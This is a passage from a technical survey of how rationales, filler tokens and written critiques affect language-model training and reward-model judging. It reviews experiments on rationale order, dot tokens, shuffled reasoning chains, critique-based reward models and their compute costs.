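Later studies of larger models support the finding about order. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who developed dementia above a randomly chosen person who did not, which is 0.5 for guessing. Trained on labels alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.782 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.771. Adding a rationale before the label lowered these scores to 0.738 and 0.676, while putting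 the same text after the label raised them to 0.814 and 0.788. The gains over labels alone could be noise because the test set had only 853 people, and Su and colleagues describe the answer-first models only as matching the label-only ones.

Su and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from a mismatch between how the rationales were written and how the student has to produce them. The model that wrote them was given each person's outcome, so it was explaining a known result. A student that writes the rationale first has to explain a result it hasn't predicted yet. Bad rationales don't seem to be the cause, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly. The mismatch would also arise for any rationale written from a labelled preference pair, including RDPO's, if a model had to write it before giving a verdict.

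In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) trained each of two 7-billion-parameter models, which take images and text, to give the answer either before or after the explanation, then asked for one order or the other at test time. On a task of judging whether an image supports a sentence, answering first gave the higher score for both models and all three labels, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. Results on two other benchmarks were mixed. Because each model used the same weights for both orders, these differences come entirely from what it wrote before its answer. But Liang and colleagues didn't train a model on labels alone, so their results don't show whether the explanations improved the weights.

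In a smaller test with a 2-billion-parameter video model and 900 training examples, *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also reports that rationales before the answer made the model worse, while one or two sentences of rationale after the answer were enough for strong gains.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) is the closest of these studies to preference training, because its student model rates the quality of chatbot and human conversations. Shah, Cogill and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 conversations, each with a naturalness rating and an explanation of it. They call these "label-explanation pairs", which suggests that the rating came first. Three other models supplied the ratings and explanations. In the control runs, the researchers replaced the explanations with random words. The table gives the mean squared error of the ratings, so lower is better. The second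 column averages the results for six datasets.

| Text added to each rating | Test set rated by people | Six test sets rated by models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0175 | 0.0180 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0128 | 0.0174 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0125 | 0.0154 |
| Real explanations | 0.0117 | 0.0125 |

On the six model-rated sets, random dictionary words produced about 10% of the improvement that real explanations did. Words drawn from the whole collection of explanations produced 35%, and words drawn from explanations of the same rating produced 47%. More than half of the gain therefore required either words specific to the conversation or a coherent order. Shah and colleagues didn't scramble each explanation's own words, which would have separated the effect of word choice from that of order.

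On the human-rated set, by contrast, words drawn from all the explanations did as well as the real explanations, and random dictionary words produced 81% of the improvement. The test has only 500 conversations, so the exact shares are uncertain. The three models that wrote the explanations also supplied the ratings for the other six sets, so real explanations may have helped the student imitate those models' ratings without bringing it much closer to human ratings. The same could happen when a language model labels preference pairs, explains them and later judges the results.

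Shah and colleagues think the random words act as noise that keeps the student from overfitting. This explanation conflicts with Wadhwa and colleagues' test, where irrelevant words had no effect. Perhaps Wadhwa and colleagues stopped training early enough to prevent the overfitting that noise would otherwise reduce.

### From one letter to an open-ended preference

Taken at face value, Wadhwa and colleagues' results suggest that most of what a model learns from a rationale comes from relevant vocabulary. If that also held for RDPO, its gain would come from the rationales' content, but hardly from the reasons they give. A list such as "kidneys, hormones, direct, excessive, detail" would then work nearly as well as the kidney rationale.

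But a preference rationale describes two responses, so its word order carries information that word order in a multiple-choice rationale doesn't. "The chosen response is brief and the rejected one is detailed" has exactly the same words as "The chosen response is detailed and the rejected one is brief", but the opposite meaning. Once the words are scrambled, a model can't tell from them alone which quality the annotator liked, though it could recover the difference by looking at the responses themselves. In the pitching example, nearly all the key words support the same answer, so scrambling loses much less.

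The source of the words also differs. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models learned from a model several times their size, so words like "strength" could pass on associations that the students lacked. In Just and colleagues' main experiments, the model wrote its own rationales, using words it already associated with the pair, so vocabulary alone should teach it less. Zhu and colleagues also found that rationales helped considerably on some difficult tasks but helped less, or even distracted the model, on simpler ones.

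Researchers could test the vocabulary explanation by training RDPO on scrambled rationales and measuring how accurately the model ranks held-out preference pairs. They would calculate the log-ratios $d_w$ and $d_l$ from the DPO loss for each pair and count how often $d_w$ is larger. Comparing win rates would be unfair, because a model that has learned to write jumbled words might also write jumbled answers, whereas ranking doesn't require it to write anything. If scrambled rationales improved ranking accuracy as much as intact ones, and swapped rationales left it at DPO's level, then relevant words would be enough for preference learning too.

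## Blank and meaningless tokens placed before the answer

Text placed before an answer gives a model more computation before it answers, which can help even if the text is just a row of dots. In 2023, researchers found that commercial models gained nothing from such filler. Some large models now benefit from it without being trained to use it. But filler can't replace written reasoning on every task, because a model can't use it to write down a result and continue from it.

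### Wider computation, but not deeper

Transformers, the neural networks behind these language models, keep a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and update it in a series of layers. In each layer, the update at one position can use the previous layer's hidden states at that position and all earlier positions. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position.

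For a question of 50 tokens, each layer computes 50 hidden states before the answer begins. Adding 20 dots raises this to 70. The dots have no meaning, but the hidden states at their positions can hold useful intermediate results. One might hold a comparison of two numbers in the question, and another a comparison of two other numbers. In the next layer, the last position can use both. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, call this an increase in computational width.

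A calculation can have no more successive steps than the layers allow, however many dots come before the answer, because results can only move up through the layers. Writing gets around this limit because a result that reaches the top layer becomes a word, which then enters the bottom layer at the next position. Goyal and colleagues estimate that $M$ written tokens in a model with $L$ layers allow roughly $M \times L$ successive operations, while $M$ blanks allow only $L$. *State over Tokens* (2025) accordingly treats written reasoning as stored state that lets a process continue across otherwise separate passes through the network.

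Suppose a model has four layers and can do one step of a calculation in each. It could make twelve independent comparisons in a single layer, at twelve blank positions, and combine them in the layers above. But if a calculation has twelve steps that each need the previous result, the model runs out of layers after step 4, with or without blanks. If it can write intermediate results, it can write the result of step 4, then the result of step 8, and answer after step 12.

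Reasoning tokens can be useful without being good prose. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning had little effect on accuracy. Replacing whole numbers with special tokens that mean nothing to a reader improved results on one set of multiplication problems but worsened them on problems with larger numbers.

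All this bears on reward models that write or read a critique before they give a score, not on RDPO.

### Small models had to learn to use filler

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues studied faithfulness, or whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. They replaced the reasoning with periods to see whether extra computation could account for its benefit, and the periods didn't help. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post by Kshitij Sachan from the same year, reports the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

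Goyal and colleagues suspected that ordinary models had never learned to use the extra positions. They trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on text with a special pause token inserted at random places, making up 10% of each sequence. They excluded these tokens from the loss, so the models never had to predict them. During fine-tuning and testing, they added 10 or 50 pauses after each question.

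The larger model did better than a standard one on eight of nine tasks when it had pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Its exact-match score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K only went from 7.5% to 8.5%. That fits the account of width and depth, since such problems usually need several steps in sequence. (Goyal and colleagues report whichever of 10 and 50 pauses worked better on each task, which slightly favours the pauses.)

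Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Some benefit is possible with fine-tuning alone, since Wadhwa and colleagues also added filler only at that stage and their GPT-2 gained from a few "unknown" tokens before the answer. Pretraining with pauses and then leaving them out clearly helped on only two tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from computation at test time rather than from better weights.

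Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a problem that a small transformer could solve only with filler tokens, in this case dots. They chose 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list of short digit sequences sum to zero in every digit position, modulo 10. Twelve items form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. One dot can handle the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes it. With 12 items, a 34-million-parameter model answered correctly 100% of the time with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the model without dots trained for five times as many passes over the data.

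Half of the training examples behind this result had dots, and the other half had a written chain listing the pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on 14-item lists stayed at about 71%, no better than with immediate answers. When the written chains solved the problem serially, with later steps depending on earlier ones, eight of nine runs learned nothing useful about the dots. The model learned from meaningful tokens what to compute over the meaningless ones, so the gain can't be credited entirely to either content or computation. The same is true of the joint gain in the invented judge example.

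### Large models that use filler untrained

By 2026 the negative results no longer held for the largest models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that had no special training with filler. Each prompt had five solved examples containing filler, followed by a question, more filler and the request for an answer. A typical task was to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. The table gives accuracy with and without filler.

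| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given one | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

They also describe a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts from 18% to 34%. But model size alone isn't enough, since Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the last-letter task and nothing on addition.

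Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled counting and alphabet sequences scored roughly 10 points lower on the first task. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since a position can't draw on anything that comes after it.

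To test whether the dots held information specific to the question, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states stored at the dot positions for one question into the model's run on another. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. A general prompt effect, such as the dots signalling that the question is hard, couldn't cause this shift.

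They also estimated where each intermediate value appears inside the network. On the equations, adding 25 dots spread the values across many positions, but the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So the filler mostly spread an ordinary single pass over more positions, as the width-without-depth account predicts.

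### Rationales that did worse than blanks

Filler can also show whether a rationale does *harm* because of its length or its meaning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer, until they had 20,000 training examples per task. At test time the model answered each question ten times, and they took the most frequent answer as its final one.

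Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic tasks, including 50.9 on GSM8K, and helped on two sets of school science questions. They lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. Some losses were tiny, such as 0.2 points on classifying product reviews, but the loss was 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Rationales still lowered accuracy on QQP by 4.7 points after a search for better training settings. The effects went in the same direction for three other models on a subset of the tasks, and with rationales by stronger writers.

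The gains were largest on tasks where the model trained on labels alone did worst, with a correlation of about 0.93. Part of this correlation is automatic, because accuracy can't rise 40 points on a task where the model already scores 90%. But this ceiling can't explain why accuracy fell on many of the easier tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, using the share of the ten answers that agreed as the model's confidence. On 12 of the 18 tasks, fine-tuning damaged calibration less when the training included rationales. On the five tasks that improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.506 after training on labels alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. A model trained only on labels kept giving the same wrong answer to hard arithmetic questions.

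In their blank test, where accuracy matched training on labels alone, the blanks were a fixed row of numbered placeholders as long as the average rationale for each task. The test covered three tasks:

- deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (55 placeholders)
- QQP (38 placeholders)
- Winogrande, which asks whom or what a blank in a sentence refers to (32 placeholders)

Real rationales had lowered accuracy on all three, so the meaning of the text caused those losses, not the extra length or the format of a delayed answer.

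The trouble came when the student had to write its own rationales, which could mislead it in a way that blanks can't. Zhu and colleagues looked at 100 questions that only the label-trained model got right. In 75 cases the student's reasoning was illogical or missed the point, in 23 it merely restated the problem, and in 2 the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. Bad training rationales probably weren't the reason, since GPT-4o called only one of the 360 it checked unhelpful, and a human reviewer disagreed even about that one.

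They didn't run the blank test on arithmetic or any other task where rationales helped, so we can't tell from it how much of the 50.9 points on GSM8K came from extra computation. Blanks would probably recover little of it, given the serial steps in arithmetic and Goyal and colleagues' results with pauses added only in fine-tuning, but that is only a prediction.

### Irrelevant records help a small model, not a pretrained one

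In the maze experiments, records swapped between mazes worked as well as correct ones. Still, the results for the pretrained Qwen3-8B, which Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on records written out in English, suggest that the records did more than give the model room to compute. The table gives the share of test mazes solved. "Long corridors" refers to mazes from a generator not used in training.

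| Model and test mazes | Solutions only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from scratch, familiar mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model from scratch, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

Qwen3-8B solved about 1% of familiar mazes before fine-tuning and 98.0% after training on swapped records, but training on solutions alone did just as well. Compared with that baseline, the swapped records added nothing, while correct records added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. For the pretrained model, then, the content of the records did matter, at least on those mazes. (It didn't on every kind. On open, cave-like mazes, Qwen3-8B solved 61.5% after training on solutions, 53.4% with correct records and 38.1% with swapped ones.)

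Even the small model's gain isn't clearly due to extra computation, because a model trained from scratch could also learn from the general information about mazes that swapped records still contain. No run used blanks of the same length to separate this effect from that of the extra positions.

Swapped records may also be easier to write, because they don't have to fit the maze. About 36% of the records written by the small model trained on correct ones were malformed, compared with 10% for the model trained on swapped ones. This may explain why the model trained on swapped records did slightly better.

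### Reading an answer off a shuffled chain

In May 2026, Chen, Liao and colleagues compared the effects of meaning and length in a model's reasoning, without training any models. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, they had three large reasoning models solve problems from AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), CodeElo (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate science with four options). They then altered each model's written reasoning, gave it back to the same model, and started the answer so that the model had to answer at once. When they removed the reasoning and did not start the answer, two of the models reasoned afresh and solved 28% and 46% of the mathematics problems instead of none.

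The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

| What the model received | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 86.0% | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| Lines shuffled | 86.2% | 50.2% | 68.5% |
| Words shuffled | 76.5% | 19.5% | 57.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 7.0% | 20.4% | 42.4% |
| Random tokens | 4.2% | 14.2% | 38.2% |
| No chain | 1.3% | 9.8% | 42.4% |

Random tokens of the same length as the original chain gave almost none of its benefit in mathematics or science, so length alone explains very little here. It may explain slightly more than these figures suggest. Scrambled filler did worse than orderly filler in Brauer and colleagues' tests, so a chain of dots would have been a fairer control.

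In Chen and colleagues' results, shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point in mathematics, but by 2.5 to 9.6 points in programming, depending on the model, and by 2.5 points for one model in science. These results contradict their statement that the loss is less than half a point in all three domains. Order evidently matters more when the answer is itself a long, ordered text.

The mathematics result is also less surprising because the chains usually contain the answer. The chain printed as an example gives the final answer, 70, several times. For GPT-OSS-120B, hiding every occurrence of the answer cut accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, whereas deleting the question lowered it by only 2 points. This means the model is mostly looking up a result. But 73.3% is still far above the 4% it managed without a chain, so it can often reconstruct the answer from the remaining numbers. When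 all digits were masked, accuracy fell to zero.

The experiment tests how models read a finished chain. The models had written these chains in order, with each step available to the next, and the experiment provides no evidence that they could have produced the same results by writing the steps in a random order.

### From checkable answers to preferences

Most of these tasks have one correct answer that follows from the question, but the mechanism doesn't depend on this. A judge comparing two responses could check accuracy, relevance and length at separate blank positions and then combine the results, just as the small transformer combined pair sums. Some large models can now use filler tokens without being trained to, so when a judge improves by writing critiques, part of the improvement may come from the extra positions.

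The effect on preference judgments may be smaller than the effect on the equations, though. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared prompts for multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, a format closer to choosing between two responses. In eight models without built-in reasoning, repeating the question several times, which adds length but no new information, gave no improvement over asking once. Asking for written reasoning added about 4 points. The repeated questions weren't matched in length to the reasoning, so the comparison is rough.

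Preference labels also limit a judge's accuracy in a way that arithmetic answers don't. If annotators would choose the first response to some prompt 70% of the time, no judge can expect to match more than 70% of such labels, however long it computes. Blanks might help a judge apply what it has already learned about people's preferences, but it can't learn from them that these particular annotators dislike wordy responses, as it could from a rationale in the training data.

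Harm from bad reasoning would also be harder to notice in a judge than in arithmetic, where a wrong step usually produces a wrong number. A judge can pick the right response for bad reasons, as o3-mini did with the advertisements.

The shuffling result probably carries over least to preference rationales. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the words, two of the three models lost nothing in mathematics but lost 9 and 10 points in science, where the answer is a letter. A distinctive number such as 70 is easy to find among shuffled words, but a verdict of "A" is hard to find if the critique discusses both A and B throughout.

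For a judge, the natural test is to train three versions on the same labels: one that gives its verdict immediately, one that gives it after a row of dots, and one that gives it after a critique. Training would need to include the dots, in rows of several lengths, because too many can hurt performance. The difference between the critique and dot versions still wouldn't isolate the effect of content, because writing a critique adds computational depth and dots don't. Matching the depth as well requires a judge that writes its own reasoning, at the same length as the critique, without having been trained on anyone's explanations.

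## Reward models that write or read a critique before scoring

RDPO uses extra computation only during training, but a reward model that writes or reads critiques also uses it at every judgement. Extra computation is therefore most plausible here as an alternative to content in explaining the gains. In mathematics and code, a judge improves greatly just by reasoning before its verdict, without training on anyone's explanations. Using similar computation to generate short verdicts and take a vote hardly helps, so the amount of computation isn't the whole explanation either.

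### What one judgement costs

A scalar model reads the prompt twice, once with each response. Any critiques come from another model, as in Ye and colleagues' design, or from the reward model itself, as in Ankner and colleagues'. A generative judge can read both responses at once, and can write several verdicts and take a vote. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, also describes written scores such as "3 out of 5" and DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for its scoring.

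Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, each response has 250, and each critique has 100. As in the earlier calculation, a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ operations per token. The table compares how many trillions of operations it takes to judge one pair.

| Method | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B scalar model | 0 | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| 7B scalar model reading a 70B model's critiques | 200 | 169.4 | 13.4 |
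| 7B model writing its own critiques, then scoring | 200 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| 7B judge, verdict only | 1 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 7B judge, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 1,000 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| 7B judge, vote over 32 critiques | 3,200 | 54.6 | 4.3 |
| 70B scalar model | 0 | 126.0 | 10.0 |

A 7B judge could write about 8,300 tokens before using as many operations as a 70B scalar model. Writing them would take much longer, though, because a model writes tokens one at a time but reads a whole response in a single pass.

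The row with the outside critic uses the most compute. The 70B critic performs nearly all of the operations, so a "7B reward model with critiques" is a 77B system. Comparing it with a plain 7B model gives little evidence about what critiques do.

### Critiques from another model

Ye and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human-labelled pairs, starting from three models and using critiques written by six. They instructed every critic to write one short paragraph. The table gives some of the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent.

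| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B base | None | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| | Command R 35B | 28.2 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| Command R 35B | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
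| | Command R 35B | 34.9 | 75.0 | 65.3 | 87.9 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

The extra text alone doesn't improve accuracy. With Llama 2 7B as the starting model, critiques from its chat version lowered accuracy in three of the four categories, while critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised it in all four. The critiques may have differed somewhat in length, but that is unlikely to explain a 32-point gap on reasoning.

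Command R is the Command 35B base model after further fine-tuning, which included a lot of preference data. Critiques written by Command R raised the reasoning score by 6.9 points when the reward model started from the base model. When the reward model started from Command R itself, they lowered the reasoning score by 2.4 points and the safety score by almost 10. If critiques helped by giving the reward model more tokens to compute with, they should have helped both reward models. The results make more sense if the critiques passed on skill at judging preferences that the base model lacked and Command R already had.

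(The low chat scores are strange. Most of these models did far worse than a coin on ordinary chat, which is the easiest category for good reward models. With more training pairs, chat accuracy rose to 91%. So the baseline with 5,000 pairs was badly undertrained, and critiques had a lot of room to help.)

This also affects the claims about sample efficiency. On the RewardBench average, Ye and colleagues found these equivalents for 5,000 pairs with critiques:

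| Critic | Pairs needed without critiques |
|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat | About 62,000 |
| Command R+ (about 103B) | About 90,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | More than 200,000 |

When the critique version was also trained on more pairs, with Command R+ as the critic, its advantage was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and had nearly vanished by 200,000. On trick questions, it stayed ahead at every size. The paper's statement that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs comes from the last row of the table. That figure covers only training labels, though, and a developer who saves 195,000 labels this way has to run GPT-4 Turbo on every response the reward model scores.

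Ye and colleagues considered whether their method only passes on knowledge from the critic. They asked Command R+ to score each response directly from 0 to 10, and counted a pair as correct if the chosen response got the higher score. They reasoned that if the gain came from the critic's own judgements, these direct scores should do about as well as a reward model that reads its critiques.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
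|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, score only | 54.6% | 27.7% | 67.1% | 6.7% |
| Command R+, critique and then score | 56.7% | 36.4% | 72.9% | 36.9% |
| Command 35B base, trained, reading Command R+ critiques | 30.7% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 81.4% |

The paper concludes that critiques are not merely a form of knowledge transfer, but its baseline can't support this. The baseline's 6.7% accuracy is far below chance, since random scores from 0 to 10 would put the chosen response ahead about 45% of the time. Command R+ probably gave both responses the same score in most reasoning pairs, and a tie counts as a mistake. Writing a critique may have raised accuracy to 36.9% only by making ties less common. The reward model without critiques scored 71.8% on these pairs, so the direct scores don't set an upper limit on what a model could learn from Command R+.

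A fairer test would show Command R+ both responses together and have it choose between them. Another would give the reward model only the critic's overall score, without the reasons. If a score such as 7/10 helped as much as a written critique, the gain would come from the critic's verdict rather than its reasons.

### A model that writes its own critiques

Ankner and colleagues avoid much of this problem. The same 405-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs for both of their reward models, so the plain scalar model had the stronger model's verdicts too, and only the critiques are extra. Their final training step uses the loss

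$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big) - \lambda\big[\log p(c_w \mid x,y_w) + \log p(c_l \mid x,y_l)\big]$$

where $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the model's own critiques of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term trains the score. The second keeps the model able to write critiques, with a weight $\lambda$ that plays much the same role as $\gamma$ in RDPO.

Writing critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one, with gains in every category. Critiques improved win rate less when the models picked the best of 16 responses, adding 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger.

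Ankner and colleagues sampled several critiques per response and averaged the scores. This multiplied the computation but raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B, whereas the first critique had raised accuracy by several points.

In the second, they trained the scoring part on the 405B model's critiques instead of the model's own. The model still wrote its own critiques at test time, so it had the same kind of extra computation as before. Accuracy fell at both sizes, and the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points. These losses are larger than the gains from critiques, so both models ended up below the plain scalar ones. A model can therefore use extra computation without any gain. The result also fits poorly with a simple content explanation, because the 405B model's reasons were presumably better. The critiques used in training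 needed to resemble the ones the model would rely on at test time.

It is still unclear how much of the gain requires writing a critique at test time. Training with the critique loss could have improved the weights on its own, as training on rationales placed after the answer did for Wadhwa and colleagues' student models. Testing this would require a model trained with both loss terms that scores the response directly, without writing a critique, and Ankner and colleagues' comparisons don't include one.

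### The same judge with reasoning on and off

Some recent models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, using the same weights. Comparing the two modes is a clean test of rationale-free chain of thought, meaning reasoning from a model that never trained on supplied explanations of preferences. These tests usually use Qwen3, a family of open models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, not specifically to judge.

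Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench with reasoning off, with reasoning off and a majority of three votes, and with reasoning on. They showed every pair in both orders. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of tokens the judge wrote per 100 it read, calculated from their compute figures.

| Judge and category | Reasoning off | Three votes | Reasoning on | Tokens written per 100 read, off → on |
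|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Chat | 86.5% | 88.6% | 93.0% | 20 → 60 |
| 1.7B, Chat Hard | 46.6% | 45.6% | 60.1% | 32 → 115 |
| 1.7B, Safety | 71.6% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 26 → 71 |
| 1.7B, Reasoning | 65.8% | 65.7% | 86.9% | 30 → 280 |
| 4B, Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 18 → 75 |
| 4B, Chat Hard | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 30 → 145 |
| 4B, Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.7% | 24 → 86 |
| 4B, Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 96.1% | 30 → 220 |

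The gains are 19 and 21 points in the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. Taking three votes changed accuracy by less than a point, so not every use of extra computation gives a judge the gain that reasoning does. Votes, like filler tokens, add parallel computation but no sequential steps, and the votes mostly repeat the same mistakes.

Jayarao and colleagues put the compute for three votes at 3 times that for one verdict, and the compute for reasoning at 1.3 to 2.9 times for these two judges. On those figures, reasoning does better than three votes with less compute, but the figure for votes assumes that the judge reads the whole pair again each time. If the software processes the pair once and reuses the result, three votes from the 4B judge take only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute as one, which is less than reasoning takes. An equal-compute comparison would then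 need about four votes in the Chat and Safety categories, five in Chat Hard and seven in Reasoning. Since three votes gained 0.7 points in Reasoning, seven seem very unlikely to close a gap of 19 points.

(Their compute figures have another flaw. They list the same number of operations for reading a pair whether the judge has 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, which can't be right. The ratios within one model should still be usable. Also, a judge with reasoning "off" evidently still writes some text, so the table understates the difference between reasoning and a bare verdict.)

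In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks with reasoning on and off, keeping the prompt and sampling temperature the same. Reasoning again improved accuracy most in mathematics and code, but it helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy there. On three sets of preference pairs, the 4B judge used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning on. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helped judges compare legal answers in Chinese, and that telling the judge which language to reason in made no consistent difference.

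Reasoning can help with chat as well as mathematics. The 4B judge was already right on 95% of ordinary chat pairs without it, so it had little room to improve. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 64.0% to 83.0% on the same pairs, and badly formatted answers were equally common with and without reasoning. The Chat Hard pairs include trick questions in which the worse response looks more attractive but fails to do what the user asked. A judge can catch that by checking the response against the request, just as it could count the characters in the advertisements that were supposed to stay under 100. After examining individual cases, Zhang and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps when a judgement requires explicit verification and can hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations.

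On/off tests of reasoning are less clean for some commercial models because their reasoning can't be turned off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families and notes that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning.

### Criteria that the judge doesn't have to work out

Jayarao and colleagues also turned reasoning off and gave judges a separate written rubric for each part of RewardBench. On safety, rubrics raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, using 1.26 times the compute of a plain verdict. Reasoning raised it to only 87.7%, using 1.5 times the compute of a plain verdict. In mathematics and code, reasoning did better, reaching 96.1% compared with 78.5% for rubrics.

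A judge can find an arithmetic error by working through the steps, but it can't deduce how much caution a particular benchmark rewards in a chatbot.

Part of the 11-point gain comes from safety rubrics that contain the answer. The rubric for dangerous requests lists refusal as the correct behaviour, so when one response refuses and the other complies, the judge can pick the refusal without assessing which is better. A general rubric that covered both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful would be a better test.

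The content of the text the judge read mattered more than the amount. With seven solved examples in the prompt, the 4B judge used 7 to 9 times as much compute as it did for a plain verdict. Its scores rose by 9 points on Chat Hard, 7.5 on safety, and 2 on mathematics and code, but fell by 1 point on chat.

### A small judge that writes against a large one that doesn't

If critiques helped only by adding computation, a developer could add it with a larger scalar model instead. Ankner and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Their 8B model with critiques beat the 70B scalar model on chat and safety. At the lengths used in the computation table, the 8B model would take about 18 trillion operations per pair, about a seventh of the 70B model's 126 trillion.

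*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own reasoning reward models with many scalar ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a few of these models.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | No | 61.7 | 71.4 | 49.7 | 85.5 |
| Skywork 8B | No | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron 340B | No | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
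| Xue and colleagues, 7B | Yes | 66.9 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 92.9 |
| Xue and colleagues, 14B | Yes | 75.3 | 75.6 | 60.9 | 93.3 |

Their 14B model beat a 340B scalar model in all four categories, by 16 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. At the lengths in the cost table, it could write about 21,000 tokens per pair before using as many operations as the larger model.

But these models differ in age, training data and starting point, and those differences clearly have large effects. InternLM2 7B beat the 340B model by almost 12 points in mathematics without generating any text, and it also beat Xue and colleagues' 7B model there. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best scalar model and the reasoning model both average 70.1% overall. A convincing test would train a small judge with critiques and a large one without them on the same pairs, with equal compute per judgement. Ankner and colleagues come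 closest, since they trained their two models on the same pairs and labels.

### Checking answers or just producing more of them

In mathematics a developer has another use for the computation. Instead of judging solutions, a model can solve the problem many times and take the most common final answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with generative verification at equal cost. They count the cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ written checks each as

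$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

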